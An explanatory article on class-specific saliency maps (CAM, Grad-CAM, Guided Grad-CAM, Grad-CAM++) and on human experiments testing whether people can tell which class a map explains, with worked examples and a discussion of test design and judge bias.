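# Can people tell which class a saliency map explains?

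## Saliency maps and the class they are computed for

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that counted towards one class in an image classifier. It is usually a coloured heatmap over the photograph or a grey picture in which individual pixels stand out. Attribution methods produce these maps by assigning each part of an input a share of the model's score for a class. They belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the workings of neural networks understandable to people. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies, describes them as the field's most common approach to explaining image classification. One such method, Grad-CAM, had more than 20,000 citations by the time of that review.

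Each saliency map is computed for one class, so maps for different classes should look different. If the maps for "dog" and "cat" on the same photograph look alike, they can't show a viewer why the classifier scored one above the other. One obvious check is to show people a map and ask which class it explains. Researchers have done this since 2016 with different methods and different questions, and their results are hard to interpret without some idea of how a map is computed.

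### One score per class, one map per score

The methods below all apply to convolutional neural networks, which slide small learned filters across an image, layer upon layer. The output of one filter is a feature map: a grid of numbers, large wherever the filter's pattern occurs. From the last feature maps the network computes one number for every class on its list, the class score $S_c(I)$ for class $c$ and image $I$. A standard classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, puts out 1,000 of these. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

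$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(S_{c'})}$$

The model's prediction is the class with the highest score, but an attribution method can explain any of the other 999 scores too. Whoever runs the method has to pick a target class, which is the class whose score the method traces back to the image, whether or not the model predicted it. One attribution method can therefore produce as many maps for a single image as there are classes.

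In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) used one photograph of a domed building to make a map for each of the network's five highest-scoring classes. They kept the network and method the same and changed only the target class. The "dome" map marks the round upper part of the building, and the "palace" map marks the flat part below.

Most methods start from the class score before the softmax. A class's probability can rise just because a rival's score falls, so a map of the probability would mix evidence for the target class with evidence against the other classes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave this reason for using the raw score when they generated artificial images to maximise one class, and they used the same score for their saliency maps.

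### Pixel maps and region maps

Those saliency maps were made with the plain-gradient method. For each pixel, it computes the derivative of the class score, which measures how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly. The map shows the size of that derivative as brightness but not its sign, so a pixel that would raise the score if its value increased can look identical to one that would lower it.

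Zeiler and Fergus (2013) developed Deconvolution in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to inspect the middle layers of a network. It runs one chosen activation backwards through the layers to produce a pattern of pixels. Guided Backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) in *Striving for Simplicity*, combines Deconvolution with plain gradients and gives cleaner, sharper pictures than either. The three methods differ mainly in how they pass values back through one kind of unit, and this difference matters a great deal for whether people can tell which class a map explains.

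Class activation mapping, or CAM, is the method behind the dome and the palace. It marks regions rather than pixels, and it needs a particular kind of network. In such a network each of the last feature maps shrinks to a single number, its average over all positions (global average pooling), and each class score is a weighted sum of those numbers. Write $f_k(x,y)$ for the value of feature map $k$ at position $(x,y)$, and $w_k^c$ for the learned weight that connects feature map $k$ to class $c$. Leaving aside the constant that turns a total into an average, the score is

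$$S_c = \sum_k \Big[\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)\Big]\, w_k^c = \sum_{x,y} \Big[\sum_k f_k(x,y)\, w_k^c\Big]$$

The second form only changes the order of the sums. Its inner part is the map:

$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k f_k(x,y)\, w_k^c$$

The cells of the map add up to the class score, so each cell's value is literally a share in the score. The feature maps $f_k$ are the same for every class, so the "dome" and "palace" maps differ only because their weights differ.

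The drawback is that many networks have several further layers between the last feature maps and the scores, so there is no single weight $w_k^c$ to use. Zhou and colleagues removed these layers and retrained the networks, which in most cases lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points.

### Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, found a way to get class-specific weights out of a network without rebuilding it. The name is short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. One runs the image through the network, picks a target class $c$, and takes its score before the softmax, written $y^c$. Then one chooses a convolutional layer, normally the last, and computes the derivative of $y^c$ with respect to every cell $(i,j)$ of every feature map $A^k$ in that layer. The average of those derivatives over the $Z$ cells of a feature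 map is that feature map's weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The Grad-CAM map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, followed by a ReLU, the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to keep only the features that raise the target class's score. They reasoned that negative cells probably belong to other objects in the picture. Without the ReLU, the maps sometimes highlighted those objects too.

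Apart from the ReLU, CAM is a special case of Grad-CAM. In the kind of network CAM needs, the derivative of $y^c$ with respect to any cell of $A^k$ is $w_k^c / Z$. The average over all cells is therefore the same, so the Grad-CAM weights are the CAM weights divided by a constant, and scaling the map for display removes that constant. In other networks, $\alpha_k^c$ is an approximation that treats everything above the chosen layer as linear, and the cells of the weighted sum may no longer add up to the score.

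Grad-CAM maps are coarse. For VGG-16 and AlexNet, two standard networks of the period, the grid has 14 by 14 cells, which is enough to find a cat but not to show its stripes. Guided Grad-CAM adds the detail back. It enlarges the heatmap to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation, and multiplies it pixel by pixel with the Guided Backpropagation map $B^c$ for the same class:

$$L^c_{\text{Guided Grad-CAM}} = \text{enlarge}\left(L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}}\right) \odot B^c$$

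Here $\odot$ stands for multiplication of matching pixels.

### A cat on the left, a dog on the right

In a toy example, a photograph shows a cat on the left and a dog on the right, and the network's last layer has only two feature maps, each two cells by two. $A^1$ fires on the cat and $A^2$ fires on the dog. The derivatives of the "cat" score with respect to the four cells of $A^1$ are 1.0, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7. Their average, 0.8, is the weight of $A^1$ for "cat". The weight of $A^2$ for "cat" is −0.5, since dog features lower the "cat" score. For "dog", the weight of $A^1$ is −0.4 and the weight of $A^2$ is 0.9.

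| Cell | $A^1$ | $A^2$ | "cat": $0.8A^1 - 0.5A^2$ | "cat" map after ReLU | "dog": $-0.4A^1 + 0.9A^2$ | "dog" map after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| top left | 4 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | −1.6 | 0 |
| top right | 0 | 2 | −1.0 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| bottom left | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | −0.8 | 0 |
| bottom right | 0 | 4 | −2.0 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The "cat" map highlights the left side and the "dog" map highlights the right, although both are computed from the same two feature maps. Anyone who can see the photograph can tell which class each map is for.

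Guided Grad-CAM also depends on the class, because it multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM heatmap. Suppose Guided Backpropagation gives a value of 0.5 to a pixel on the cat's ear, top left, and to a pixel on the dog's ear, top right, whichever class is chosen. These values alone wouldn't help tell the classes apart. Multiplying by the "cat" heatmap changes the cat and dog pixels to 1.6 and 0, and multiplying by the "dog" heatmap changes them to 0 and 0.9. (This ignores the slight blur that interpolation adds where the two halves meet.) The fine detail comes from Guided Backpropagation, and in this example all of the information about the class comes from Grad-CAM.

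The same numbers show something that Grad-CAM leaves out. If the four weights were CAM weights, the columns before the ReLU would add up to the class scores: 1.8 for "cat" and 3.0 for "dog". With only these two classes, the softmax would give "dog" about 77% and "cat" about 23%, so the model would predict a dog. Yet the "cat" map is every bit as crisp as the "dog" map. The ReLU has deleted the evidence against the cat, and once one scales both maps so that their brightest cell equals one, as is usual for display, they are equally bright as well. A clean map for a class is therefore no sign that the model predicted that class. (Selvaraju and colleagues do have a variant that shows the deleted part. It flips the sign of the gradients, and here it would mark the dog as the thing to remove if one wanted a higher "cat" score.)

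### Class-discriminative, faithful, popular

A saliency map is class-discriminative if a viewer can tell its target class apart from other classes by looking at it. Selvaraju and colleagues, who made this one of two requirements for a good visual explanation (the other is high resolution), define a class-discriminative map as one that localises the target category in the image. The two definitions usually agree, but they can differ when a network relies on context. If a classifier recognised boats by the water around them, its "boat" map would miss the boat, but a viewer who had to choose between "boat" and "car" would probably still answer correctly. The experiments with human judges score the viewer's answer.

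A related numerical measure, class sensitivity, is how much a method's map changes when only the target class changes. Measuring it requires no human participants, but it is not a substitute for testing people, because two maps can differ in thousands of pixels without differing in any way that a person could use.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, from plausibility, how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either without the other. The paper is about language models, but its terms also apply well to saliency maps, where a map is faithful if it reflects the computation the model actually performed.

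The same goes for faithfulness and class discrimination, as the toy network shows. If its weights change to 0.8 and 0.7 for "cat" and to 0.7 and 0.8 for "dog", the "cat" map becomes 3.2, 1.4, 1.6, 2.8 and the "dog" map becomes 2.8, 1.6, 1.4, 3.2, reading each grid from top left to bottom right. Both animals are highlighted in both maps, and a viewer would struggle to say which map was for which class. The maps are still faithful, because this network uses both animals as evidence for both classes, and a method that drew two separate pictures would misrepresent it. Conversely, a program that ignored the network and coloured in the cat whenever someone typed "cat" would produce perfectly class-discriminative pictures with no faithfulness. So judges may fail to name the class because of either the method or the model, and their success alone doesn't show that the method is faithful.

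Faithfulness is also harder to test, because nobody has the true explanation to compare a map against. Selvaraju and colleagues used occlusion as a stand-in. They masked patches of the image, recorded how much the class score changed, and checked whether the map had marked the patches that most affected the score. Other stand-ins rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because conclusions vary across tasks and models.

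If people rate a map highly, or trust the model more after seeing it, that is weak evidence that the map is class-discriminative. In a separate test of trust, Selvaraju and colleagues showed people maps from two networks that had made the same correct prediction and asked which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to +2. Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, had people rate on a five-point scale how well the maps justified a classifier's mistakes, and how consistently they marked the same parts of a bird from one photograph to the next. Neither rating required people to work out a class, and the ratings ranked the methods differently from a task that did. Müller's review found that across the literature, saliency maps often raised people's stated trust in a model without improving their performance with it.

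### Three ways to put the question

Experimenters have used three kinds of task to test whether people can tell which class a saliency map explains. The tasks differ in what people see and in the chance level, which is the accuracy expected from guessing (one divided by the number of options).

In the naming task, the judge sees one map and says which class it explains. The shorter of the two *Grad-CAM* papers (Selvaraju, Das and colleagues, 2016) describes the standard version. The photograph contains objects of two annotated categories, the map is for one of them, and the judge picks between the two, so chance is 50%.

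In the map-choice task, the judge sees maps for several classes and picks the one for the true class. Samuel and colleagues showed the original photograph with four maps, one for each of the model's four highest-scoring classes, so chance accuracy was 25%.

In the output-prediction task, the judge uses one or more maps to say which class the model predicted. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) reports a version with two options, the true label and one wrong label that the model had either chosen or ranked second. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked people to predict a network's output on new images. A judge can often do well at output prediction without reading the map, by recognising what is in the photograph and assuming that the model got it right. The 2022 experiment therefore included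 a control group that answered the same question with no map.

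## Naming the class from one map: the Grad-CAM experiment

Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution produce sharp pictures, but these look nearly identical for different classes. When Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM, they tested whether people could name the class more often when those pictures were multiplied by a Grad-CAM heatmap. They gave the naming task to 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid online jobs.

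### One map, two possible answers

The photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of everyday scenes labelled with 20 kinds of object. Selvaraju and colleagues used only validation images with exactly two annotated categories. In a photograph of a person on a horse, for example, each map has one right answer and one plausible wrong answer. They made the maps from VGG-16 and AlexNet, both trained further on VOC photographs, using four techniques: Deconvolution, Guided Backpropagation, and the product of each with the Grad-CAM heatmap (called Deconvolution Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM).

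The experiment used 90 image-category pairs, each consisting of a photograph and one of its two categories as the target class. Each of the four techniques produced one map per pair, for a total of 360 maps. Each map received nine answers, which gave 810 answers per technique and 3,240 in all, or about 75 per worker.

A worker saw a single map and was asked, "Which of the two object categories is depicted in the image?" The answer options were the two categories in the photograph.

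The workers didn't see the photograph itself, as Selvaraju and colleagues note in the later journal version of the paper. This made the task harder, because they had to recognise a cat, for example, from a sketchy picture of edges and textures. If they had seen the photograph, a bright patch on the left would have been enough to pick out the cat on the left. A wrong answer can therefore mean either that the map marked the wrong object or that it marked the right one and the worker couldn't make it out, and the accuracy figures don't separate these cases.

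The question is worded in terms of what the picture shows, so a worker could answer it without knowing that a neural network was involved. This is mostly an advantage, since nobody has to learn how to read a saliency map first. But if a map shows both objects equally clearly, the worker can't tell which answer is right and will probably name whichever object is easier to see.

In the short 2016 paper, Selvaraju and colleagues describe making maps for one of the two categories in each photograph, so the 90 pairs would come from 90 photographs. In the longer versions, they describe making maps for both categories, so the pairs would come from 45. It is also unclear how they divided the pairs between the two networks, because using four techniques on both networks for every pair would give 720 maps rather than 360. They don't report accuracy separately for each network, so we can't tell whether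 maps from VGG-16, the more accurate of the two, were easier to name.

### Sixty-one per cent, once or twice

| Technique | Accuracy | Correct answers out of 810 |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 44.44% | 360 |
| Deconvolution | 53.33% | 432 |
| Deconvolution Grad-CAM, journal text | 60.37% | 489 |
| Deconvolution Grad-CAM, conference text | 61.23% | 496 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 61.23% | 496 |

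Selvaraju and colleagues published only the percentages. The counts in the last column follow from them by arithmetic.

Deconvolution Grad-CAM has two rows because its reported score changed between versions of the paper. In the 2017 conference version, Selvaraju and colleagues report 61.23% for both Deconvolution Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, but write that Guided Grad-CAM performed best of all the methods. In the December 2019 journal version, they repeat that claim but report 60.37% for Deconvolution Grad-CAM. Only the lower score is consistent with the claim.

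The journal version gives the new number without explaining the change. The most likely explanation is a copying error in the earlier versions, which listed the Guided Grad-CAM figure twice. The arithmetic gives this some support. The new figure, 60.37%, looks like a real count because it equals 489 correct answers out of 810, and only about one in twelve percentages with two decimals corresponds to a whole number of answers. The correction changes little, because a lead of seven answers in 810 is well within sampling error.

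Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation start almost nine percentage points apart, but multiplying each by the heatmap narrows the gap to less than one point. That fits the cat-and-dog example, where all of the information about the class came from the heatmap.

Selvaraju and colleagues emphasise the gain of 16.79 percentage points over Guided Backpropagation. This gain is large partly because workers using Guided Backpropagation alone scored below the 50% expected from guessing, which can happen if the more conspicuous object is more often the wrong answer. Adding the heatmap to Deconvolution gained only 7.04 points. The heatmap helped workers name the class more often, but even with the best technique they got nearly four in ten answers wrong, although the question had only two options and the categories were mostly easy to tell apart.

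The Grad-CAM paper also concludes that Deconvolution is more class-discriminative than Guided Backpropagation, even though Guided Backpropagation makes more attractive pictures. This conclusion is shakier, because the same paper describes both methods as giving nearly identical maps for different classes. If that is right, workers had almost no class information to read from either method, and the gap between 44% and 53% could come from which object each method draws more clearly.

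### The heatmap that nobody saw

Every map the workers saw was a pixel picture, either alone or multiplied by the Grad-CAM heatmap. None was a plain Grad-CAM heatmap. Readers can easily miss this because Selvaraju and colleagues attribute the improvement to Grad-CAM, which many readers know only as a coloured heatmap over a photograph.

The omission makes sense given the rest of the design. Without its photograph, a 14-by-14 heatmap is a blurry patch of colour with no ears or wheels to recognise, so a worker could do little better than guess from the patch's size and position.

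The experiment offers indirect evidence about the heatmap, which is the only difference between the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps. The 136 additional correct answers with Guided Grad-CAM must therefore come from the heatmap. It probably helped by dimming the other object often enough for people to notice.

People wouldn't necessarily score 61% with the plain heatmap. They might do much better if they saw it on top of the photograph, because a real cat is easier to recognise than a sketch of one. They might do worse in photographs where the two objects overlap, since a coarse patch over a person on a horse covers some of both. The experiment didn't test this.

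A test without human judges gives another reason not to treat the two kinds of map as interchangeable. In the conference paper, Selvaraju and colleagues took captions that each described one boxed region of a photograph, computed a map for each caption, and divided the map's average brightness inside the box by its average brightness outside. A map that highlights everything equally scores 1.0. Guided Backpropagation scored 2.32 and plain Grad-CAM 3.27. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those two maps together, scored 6.38, so it was more concentrated on the right region than either map alone. The test used captions rather than classes, but the same could well be true of the maps in the naming task. If so, some of the workers' success came from combining the two methods.

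The other evidence that plain heatmaps mark the right object also came from automatic tests. In one, Selvaraju and colleagues kept every part of a heatmap above 15% of its maximum, drew a box around the largest connected patch, and compared it with a hand-drawn box. On ImageNet with VGG-16, Grad-CAM's boxes had an error rate of 56.51% for the network's top prediction, against 61.12% for boxes derived from plain gradients. Grad-CAM also did better than a rival method in a pointing game, where the brightest point of the map has to fall on the object. A person who can see the photograph could presumably name the class from a map that marks the right object, but testing this would have required a naming task with heatmaps.

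### A correct name for a class the model rejects

Someone who correctly names the class a map explains still can't tell from it what the model predicted, because a map can be just as clear for a class the model ranked lower, as in the cat-and-dog example.

In an extreme case elsewhere in the journal paper, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat very slightly, so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell to about $10^{-20}$, and that of "tiger cat" to less than $10^{-16}$. The heatmaps for these two classes still highlighted the dog and the cat. The heatmap for "airliner" seemed to highlight the background.

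Selvaraju and colleagues present this as a strength of Grad-CAM, since the heatmaps still highlighted the dog and the cat after an attack that completely fooled the classifier. But in the naming task, judges who saw the photograph with the "boxer" and "tiger cat" heatmaps could easily name both classes, with no hint that the network had practically ruled them out. They would find it harder to name the class for the "airliner" heatmap, which explains the actual prediction.

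### Later studies told people the class

In the trust experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues told all 54 workers the name of the predicted object. The workers rated VGG-16 as more reliable than AlexNet, by an average of +1.00 out of a possible +2 with Guided Backpropagation maps and +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM maps. So they could pick the better network from Guided Backpropagation maps, even though people hadn't been able to name the class from such maps. They did this without relying on the ability to tell two classes apart, perhaps by judging how complete or tidy the object looked.

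The best-known successor to Grad-CAM also came with a study in which people knew the class. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, set out to fix a weakness in how Grad-CAM computes its weights. Because each weight is an average over all cells, a feature map that responds in only a few of them gets a low weight. In their illustration, three feature maps of 80 cells each respond to different parts of an object, in 15, 4 and 2 cells. The derivative is 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere. The Grad-CAM weights are then 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smaller parts almost vanish from the heatmap. Grad-CAM++ replaces the average with a weighted sum of the positive derivatives:

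$$w_k^c = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}^{kc}\, \text{ReLU}\left(\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\right)$$

In the illustration, the coefficients $\alpha_{ij}^{kc}$ are 1/15, 1/4 and 1/2 in the responding cells of the three feature maps. Each feature map therefore gets a weight of 1, and all parts of the object show up equally. This weighting is meant to make the map cover more of the object, or more of the objects when a photograph contains several of the same kind.

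Chattopadhyay and colleagues chose five ImageNet classes that VGG-16 classified especially well and used all 250 validation images from them. For each image they made one map with Grad-CAM and one with the newer Grad-CAM++. Each map was the photograph multiplied by the heatmap, so the unmarked parts went dark. Thirteen people with no knowledge of deep learning saw both maps next to the original photograph, without knowing which method had made which. They were told the image's class, then picked the map they felt best described the object, or answered "same".

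Each image was worth one point, split equally among its 13 votes. Over the 250 images, Grad-CAM++ scored 109.69 points (1,426 votes), Grad-CAM scored 56.08 (729 votes), and "same" scored 84.23 (1,095 votes). Excluding the votes for "same", about two in three went to Grad-CAM++.

This is evidence that people like a map to cover the whole object. It is weaker evidence that Grad-CAM++ makes people trust the model more, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues considered it strong. Their own measurements on VOC 2012 photographs also support the first interpretation. With the same brightness threshold of 0.25 applied to both methods' maps, the overlap with the annotated boxes was 0.38 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.28 for Grad-CAM.

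A map can cover more of an object without better distinguishing its class. For telling two breeds of dog apart, a map limited to the face might be more useful than one that covers the whole animal. Because the participants already knew the class, the maps didn't have to convey it. They never compared maps for two different classes on the same photograph, so a program that outlined the main object regardless of the target class might have won the vote. The result is consistent with the naming experiment but is no substitute for repeating it.

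*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) gave its participants even more help. They saw a photograph with a curve drawn around the target object, along with a grid of Grad-CAM visualisations from a ResNet-50 network, and selected every visualisation they thought faithfully captured the object, or none. This is a sensible way to study how people judge the fit between a map and an object, but participants didn't have to work out the object from the map, as the Mechanical Turk workers did.

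The original question would be easy to repeat with newer methods, because many of them change only how Grad-CAM weights its feature maps. *Ablation-CAM* (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) sets each weight by removing a feature map and measuring how the class score changes. *Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (2020) introduces XGrad-CAM, which chooses weights to meet two mathematical conditions, Sensitivity and Conservation, as closely as possible. Either method's heatmaps could replace Grad-CAM's in the same 90 pairs, with the same two options.

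A search found no later paper that asked people the two-category question again, but one may exist. Desai and Ramaswamy evaluated Ablation-CAM subjectively as well as objectively, and their work may include a test of this kind.

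## How images with several objects affect the test

The two-category question would be easy to repeat with newer methods, but the result depends on which photographs the judges see and what else is on the screen. Most importantly, each photograph needs at least two objects that the judge could plausibly name.

Suppose a photograph shows only a cat, the map is for "cat", and the judge has to choose between "cat" and "bus". A judge who recognises an ear in the map will answer "cat", but would give the same answer if the map were for "bus" and showed the same ear. A correct answer therefore doesn't show whether the map depends on the class. A program that always outlined the main object, whatever the target class, would get a perfect score on trials like this. With photographs of a cat and a dog, the same program would be right only half the time, provided that each animal is the target equally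 often.

Tests with one object can still measure whether people recognise the region a map marks. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), for example, 43 participants saw a heatmap beside a masked photograph and answered "What is this object?" This test doesn't measure whether the marked region would move if the target class changed.

Alqaraawi and colleagues chose photographs with several labels for much the same reason. A map can mark the parts that belong to one label as well as those that belong to another. Their network also suited such photographs because it gave each class its own score between 0 and 1 and its own threshold, so it could detect a horse and a train in the same picture. A network that ends in a softmax divides its probability between the two, which may leave almost none for the second object.

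### Choosing the photographs

Photographs with exactly two annotated categories are the simplest choice, because every question then has two plausible answers and chance is 50%. If some photographs have more than two categories and the judge can choose any of them, the chance level varies. For example, when half the photographs have two categories and half have three, guessing is right 41.7% of the time. Offering only two of the three categories keeps chance at 50%, but the judge then has no sensible answer when the map highlights the third object.

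Annotations also leave things out. PASCAL VOC has only 20 categories, so a photograph labelled "horse" and "cow" may also contain an unlabelled fence. Networks use such things as evidence. For example, Alqaraawi and colleagues show a map for a correctly recognised train that highlights the lines below the train, presumably the rails. Highlighted rails would help a judge choose between "train" and "person", but a highlighted fence wouldn't help anyone choose between "horse" and "cow", even if it was part of the network's evidence for "horse".

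Missing labels can also make a photograph seem to contain fewer objects than it does. Selvaraju and colleagues include a photograph that the network classified as "toilet seat", though it also contains a dog. A dataset with one label per photograph would label it only "toilet seat".

Two objects are also rarely equally noticeable. Research on how people describe photographs gives some idea of the likely bias. *Subjects and Their Objects* (2016) lists size, position and type of object among the usual cues for predicting which objects people find important. Type can outweigh size. In an example from *Measuring and Predicting Tag Importance for Image Retrieval* (2016), people mention a dog more often than a larger, better-placed sofa. People also look at other people in a picture however small they are, according to *Maps of Visual Importance* (2017).

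A preference for answering "person" could matter a lot in a two-category test, because many of the photographs are likely to contain a person, and a judge who can't read the map may give that answer. The preference might be weaker for pixel maps, in which a face is harder to make out than in a photograph.

A photograph of a rider on a horse causes two further problems. First, the rider and the horse overlap. If the photograph is 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 14-by-14 heatmap is 16 pixels wide, so a cell on the rider's leg will often include some of the horse. Second, riders and horses appear together in the training data, so a network may learn to treat a rider as evidence for "horse". A faithful "horse" map would then highlight the rider, the judge would answer "person", and the experimenter would count this answer against the attribution method.

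It seems better to keep photographs in which the objects overlap, and report their results separately, than to throw them out. People in photographs are often riding, holding or sitting on something, and viewers care about those objects. *Subjects and Their Objects* reports that human descriptions of images in the COCO dataset mention 80% of the objects that a person in the picture is interacting with.

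Some pairs of categories may also be harder because their meanings are close. Vision-language models, which score how well an image matches a piece of text, turn each class name into a list of numbers, a vector. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, point out that the vectors for different classes overlap. If a method's map depends linearly on the vector, the map $V_B$ for class $B$ contains a scaled copy of the map $V_A$ for class $A$:

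$$V_B = \cos(\theta_{AB})\, V_A + R$$

Here $\theta_{AB}$ is the angle between the two vectors, and $R$ is the part of the map that comes from what is unique to $B$. Over all pairs of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average cosine was 0.59 and the lowest was 0.10. So the "dog" map may contain a good deal of the "cat" map, whatever the photograph. Linearity is only an approximation for some methods, and how similar the maps look also depends on $R$. Still, a test with cats and dogs could easily give a lower score than one with cats and buses.

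### Why both categories should be targets

Judges will favor large objects, people, and perhaps the left-hand button. Using both categories of each photograph as targets makes these preferences cancel out when the maps contain no information about the class.

Take a photograph with categories $A$ and $B$, and a method that gives the same map for both. Let $p$ be the probability that a judge who sees this map answers $A$, for whatever reason. When $A$ is the target, the judge is right with probability $p$. When $B$ is the target, the judge sees the same picture, so they still answer $A$ with probability $p$ and are right with probability $1-p$. If each target comes up equally often, the expected accuracy is

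$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The result doesn't depend on $p$, which can vary between photographs and between judges as long as targets are assigned to judges at random. With $k$ categories, all used equally often as targets, the result is $1/k$ by the same argument.

With only one target per photograph, preferences needn't cancel. Let $b$ be the probability that a judge names the larger object, and $q$ the share of trials in which the larger object is the target. If the maps contain no class information, expected accuracy is

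$$qb + (1-q)(1-b) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(b - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Suppose a judge names the larger object 80% of the time, whichever object is the target, and the larger object is the target in 40 of 100 trials. The judge gets 32 of those 40 right. In the other 60 trials, the judge names the smaller object 20% of the time and gets 12 right. The judge's total score is 44%, six points below chance, even though the maps didn't mislead the judge.

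| Larger object is the target in | Judge names it 50% of the time | 80% of the time | Always |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of trials | 50% | 44% | 40% |
| 50% of trials | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% of trials | 50% | 56% | 60% |

The bottom row is more worrying in practice because a score of 56% looks like a modest success, so people are unlikely to investigate it.

Using equal numbers of "person" and "horse" maps doesn't remove judges' bias toward one answer, which can still hide information that the maps contain. Suppose judges answer "person" for 90% of the "person" maps and 80% of the "horse" maps. They are clearly getting some information from the maps, but their accuracy is 90% on one category and 20% on the other, or 55% overall. A judge who always answered "person" would get 50% however different the maps were. Accuracy for each category is therefore worth reporting along with the average.

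### What could explain 44.44%

The Mechanical Turk workers named the right class for only 44.44% of the Guided Backpropagation maps. That is close to the 44% in the example, and the same explanation might apply, depending on a detail that differs between versions of the Grad-CAM paper.

In the workshop paper, Selvaraju and colleagues write that they made maps "for one of the classes" in each photograph, but in the journal version they write "for each one of them". The 44.44% is the same in both, so they seem to have changed only their description of the experiment.

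If there was one target per photograph, the workers' preferences could have produced the low score even if the maps had no effect on their answers. With the 80% preference from the example, this would happen if the larger object was the target in about 37 of the 90 photographs. If workers always named the larger object, they would score exactly 44.44% if it was the target in 40 photographs. If the targets were chosen by coin toss, the larger object would be the target in 40 or fewer photographs about one time in six, so a score this low wouldn't require extraordinarily bad luck.

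This is only a possibility, because Selvaraju and colleagues don't report accuracy by object size or category, or explain how they picked the "one" class. It also doesn't easily explain the Deconvolution score, which was 53.33% on the same 90 pairs. If the larger object was the target in 40% of the pairs, workers must have named the larger object in about 78% of the Guided Backpropagation trials but only 33% of the Deconvolution trials. A general preference for large objects can't explain that difference. Different objects would have to stand out in the two kinds of picture, or part of the gap would have to be luck.

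If both categories were targets, a preference combined with identical maps would give an expected accuracy of exactly 50%, so it can't explain the score of 44.44%. If the workers answered independently, the standard error over 810 answers would be at most 1.8 percentage points, which puts the score more than three standard errors below 50%. The maps for the two classes would then probably have differed in a way that led workers to choose the wrong object, for instance if the "horse" map highlighted the rider slightly more strongly. Alternatively, the two categories may not have been tested under the same conditions, for instance if one category's map came from AlexNet and the other's from VGG-16.

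The meaning of the 61.23% for Guided Grad-CAM also depends on which of the two readings is correct. As a rough model, suppose workers read the class correctly from some share of the maps and answer from their preferences on the rest. If their preferences give 50% accuracy, they read the class from about 22% of the maps. If their preferences give 44.44%, they read it from about 30%. Either way the heatmap helped, but we can't tell how much without knowing how people would do on maps with no class information.

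### What the judge sees and how to ask

Hiding the original photograph, as in the Grad-CAM experiment, makes the naming task partly a test of whether people can recognise the marked region on its own. This is hardest with small objects, since a distant dog may be only a few smudged edges. A test of whether a map separates two classes should therefore show the photograph. People may choose the more eye-catching object more often, but when both categories are used as targets, this can't move an uninformative method's score above or below 50%.

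The way the map is drawn also matters. A coloured heatmap laid over the photograph leaves both objects visible, so the judge has to understand that they should go by the colour. A masked image makes the marked region obvious by blacking out everything else, but someone has to decide how much to leave visible. If a cat fills 5% of the photograph and the mask leaves 20% visible, at least three quarters of what the judge sees isn't cat, however good the map is. Pixel maps show fine detail but can make a well-marked object hard to recognise.

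Comparisons between methods also need masks of equal size, because a method that reveals more of the picture has an advantage. *MorphoSHAP* tests its own method, also called MorphoSHAP, against Grad-CAM and two others. The masks for those three show their highest-scoring pixels, up to the total area of the MorphoSHAP region, so the new method determines the mask size for all the others.

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, withheld class names because people could otherwise use them to choose the right prediction without using the explanation. A naming task has to show the names of both options, so it must instead hide which one is the target or the model's prediction. The screen for the trust experiment in the first long Grad-CAM paper had "Both robots predicted: Person" at the top. That was fine for a question about trust, but it would have revealed the answer in a naming task.

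In that version, the screen for the naming task showed the question "What do you see?", which is vaguer than the question in the text of the paper. A worker who sees both a horse and a rider could reasonably name whichever is clearer. Asking which class the highlighting explains would make it clearer that workers should base their answer on the map.

A "not sure" button seems easier on judges, but it complicates scoring. Suppose two maps are identical, both categories are targets, and judges press the button 20% of the time. Counting those answers as wrong gives an expected accuracy of 40%, which makes the maps look misleading when they only leave judges unsure. Counting each one as half right gives 50%, and so does leaving them out. But when the maps do contain information, leaving them out gives a cautious judge who answers only the easy questions a higher score than a bold one who answers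 them all.

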